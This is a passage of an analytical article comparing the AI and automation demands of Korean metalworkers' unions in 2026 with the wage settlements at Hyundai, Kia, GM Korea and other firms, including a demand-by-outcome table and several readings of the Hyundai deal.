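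Kia and the chapter also signed a separate accord on job security and preventing serious accidents. They agreed to respond together to the industry's transition, strengthen the company's competitiveness and "make efforts" so that this leads to stable employment. The chapter had asked for a clause protecting total employment whenever new technology came in, even if the company was struggling, whereas the accord makes job security depend on the company's success. A promise to make efforts is also very hard to enforce. The part on accidents is more encouraging, because safety had been the least developed of the union's AI demands, but 홍 mentions no rule about robots in it.

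Kia's members were due to vote on 28 August and almost certainly approved the deal. On 7 September, Financial News (2026) reviewed the carmakers' settlements and wrote that labour risks in the industry were subsiding.

GM Korea and KG Mobility had settled in July. GM Korea promised to keep the union informed about the modernisation of its plants and to assign them a new vehicle model by the third quarter of 2027. The new model may protect more jobs at GM Korea than any clause on AI could, because the chapter's members need vehicles to build. It is not known whether the settlement covers Glean or the supply chain committee. The promise to keep the union informed falls well short of the chapter's demand that GM Korea use Glean only with the chapter's agreement.

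Outside the car industry, the KMWU's results are less clear. Hyundai Steel's deal in September concerned unions at its subsidiaries, and shipyard workers were still holding partial strikes around the start of October, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *South Korean steel and shipbuilding workers hold partial strikes* (2026). The KMWU was striking over the minimum wage in mid-July, so the industry-wide talks had not settled it by then. In 2024 those talks ended on 16 July.

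This count excludes POSCO's settlement of 2 December because the steelmaker's main union belongs to the rival FKMTU. The settlement raises basic pay by 2.6%, and 홍 (2026), in *포스코 노사, 5개월 교섭 마무리…기본임금 2.6% 인상*, reports no terms on AI. Only about 120 workers joined the first strike in POSCO's history in September, and production continued, which shows how much the Hyundai chapter's numbers matter.

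### The March demands against the settlements

The table covers the KMWU's common demands and those of the Hyundai and Kia chapters in March. "Absent" means detailed accounts of a deal omit the demand. "Unknown" means the available accounts are too short to tell.

| Demand | Hyundai Motor | Kia | GM Korea | Shipyards, Hyundai Steel and industry-wide talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of AI | Partly won: information, with no fixed time | Unknown | Partly won: information on plant modernisation | Unknown |
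| Joint impact assessment | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No automation without job security | Partly won: 500 hires | Partly won: a promise to make efforts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drop the Atlas plan | Absent | Absent | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Later retirement | Partly won: if the law changes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Base pay up 149,600 won | Partly won: 100,000 won | Partly won: 100,000 won | Unknown | Unknown |

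The union did not win any of these demands in full, which is normal in pay bargaining. The chapters got two thirds of what they asked for on pay, but on AI they got only the easiest part of the easiest demand. The Hyundai deal shows no sign of the joint assessment, the more useful of the two common demands. Accounts of the Hyundai and Kia deals also do not mention the model clauses on disclosure, human judgement and monitoring that Park Sang-man described in April.

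### Three readings of the Hyundai deal

Hyundai presents the deal as the end of a costly interruption. It apologised to shareholders, customers and suppliers and said it would now concentrate on building new models. It could also claim success on technology. In March the chapter had wanted the company to drop Atlas altogether, but by August Hyundai could announce that the union regarded robotics as essential to the company's survival. Managers will cite that statement if the chapter ever tries to stop a robot at Ulsan.

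The chapter may not hold this view firmly. The union's statement to AFP after the deal covered base pay, the bonus, the retirement age and the wage peak, and AFP quotes nothing from it about AI. If the union thought it had won strong protection against robots, it would probably have said so. The omission also suggests that the chapter was not eager to publicize its new agreement with management about robots.

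The union believes Hyundai partly met its demands. It values the package at 40.84 million won per worker, a figure that also appears in 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Such totals call for some caution because most of the money is a one-off payment and unions tend to count generously. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the union valued its 2024 deal at more than 50 million won, while a Hyundai insider put the gain at around 10 million.

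The company's commitment to share information is a better argument for the union than the total. The chapter won it in a wage round, when it could not easily have won a permanent article on AI, and before any humanoid robot was scheduled for a Korean plant. The deal leaves the regular bonus to "collective bargaining" in 2027, which suggests that the full agreement will be open then. The chapter would therefore have one full renegotiation before Atlas starts work in Georgia. It could ask for notice periods and joint studies, using whatever information the company has shared by then.

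The World Socialist Web Site calls the deal a sell-out. The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation that wants workers to break with their union leaders. It argues that the union kept most of the strikes short to spare the company and called the full-day strike only so that members could "let off steam". It also says the union settled close to the company's offer and accepted promises about jobs and retirement that are worthless because they lie in the future.

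Its complaint about pay is fair on base pay but overlooks how much the bonus improved. The August strikes closed only 11,000 won of the 60,600 won gap between the two sides' positions on base pay, or about 18%. (The website puts the company's offer at 80,000 won, which would make the union's result look slightly better.) It is right to be sceptical about jobs, since by its count Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 of them in the past decade, and the deal replaces few of the people who will retire. But the promise to hire 200 people by the end of 2027 has some value. Because it includes a number and a date, the chapter would notice if Hyundai broke it and would raise it in the next talks.

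The word "imposes" in the headline is the weakest part of the case, because members had rejected first deals at four carmakers in 2024 and knew they could send their negotiators back. The website treats the 8,472 members who did not vote as a sign of distrust, but nobody knows what they thought. If all of them had voted against the deal, it would have failed by about 1,200 votes.

권 and 황's reading falls between these three: the company got automation and the union got jobs. This describes the form of the bargain well but makes it look more equal than it was. Hyundai gave 500 jobs, and in return the union accepted robots in general, with no limit on their number. In the 2023 settlement, which included 800 jobs, the chapter accepted one production method, hypercasting.

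### Separating AI from pay and retirement

Members cast one vote on the whole package, so the 61.55% does not measure support for the AI terms. A worker might have voted for the package because of the 12.7 million won, or against it because of the pay, regardless of their view of the terms on robots.

Only the promise to share information and respond jointly is purely about technology. The 500 jobs are partly about it. Lee presents them as an answer to fears about robots, but the chapter had demanded replacements for retiring staff anyway, and in early July Yang listed hiring with the retirement age rather than with AI. The planned study of monthly salaries concerns pay, though it is motivated by the fear of losing overtime to robots. A higher retirement age is related to AI only because it affects how many posts fall vacant.

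The order of events suggests the strikes were mostly about money. The two sides were reportedly close to an agreement on AI a week before the first walkout, and by the end the pay offer had clearly improved while the AI terms had, if anything, weakened. The chapter may have traded a duty to consult for a better bonus. It is just as possible that Hyundai never accepted the duty and Edaily's sources were too optimistic.

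Kia is the best comparison, since its chapter obtained the same pay and similarly vague language about the transition without striking. Kia's negotiators finished hours after Hyundai's and could copy the result, so the strikes at Hyundai may still have been necessary. But after 60 hours of strikes, Hyundai's workers did not get noticeably stronger protection against robots than Kia's workers did.
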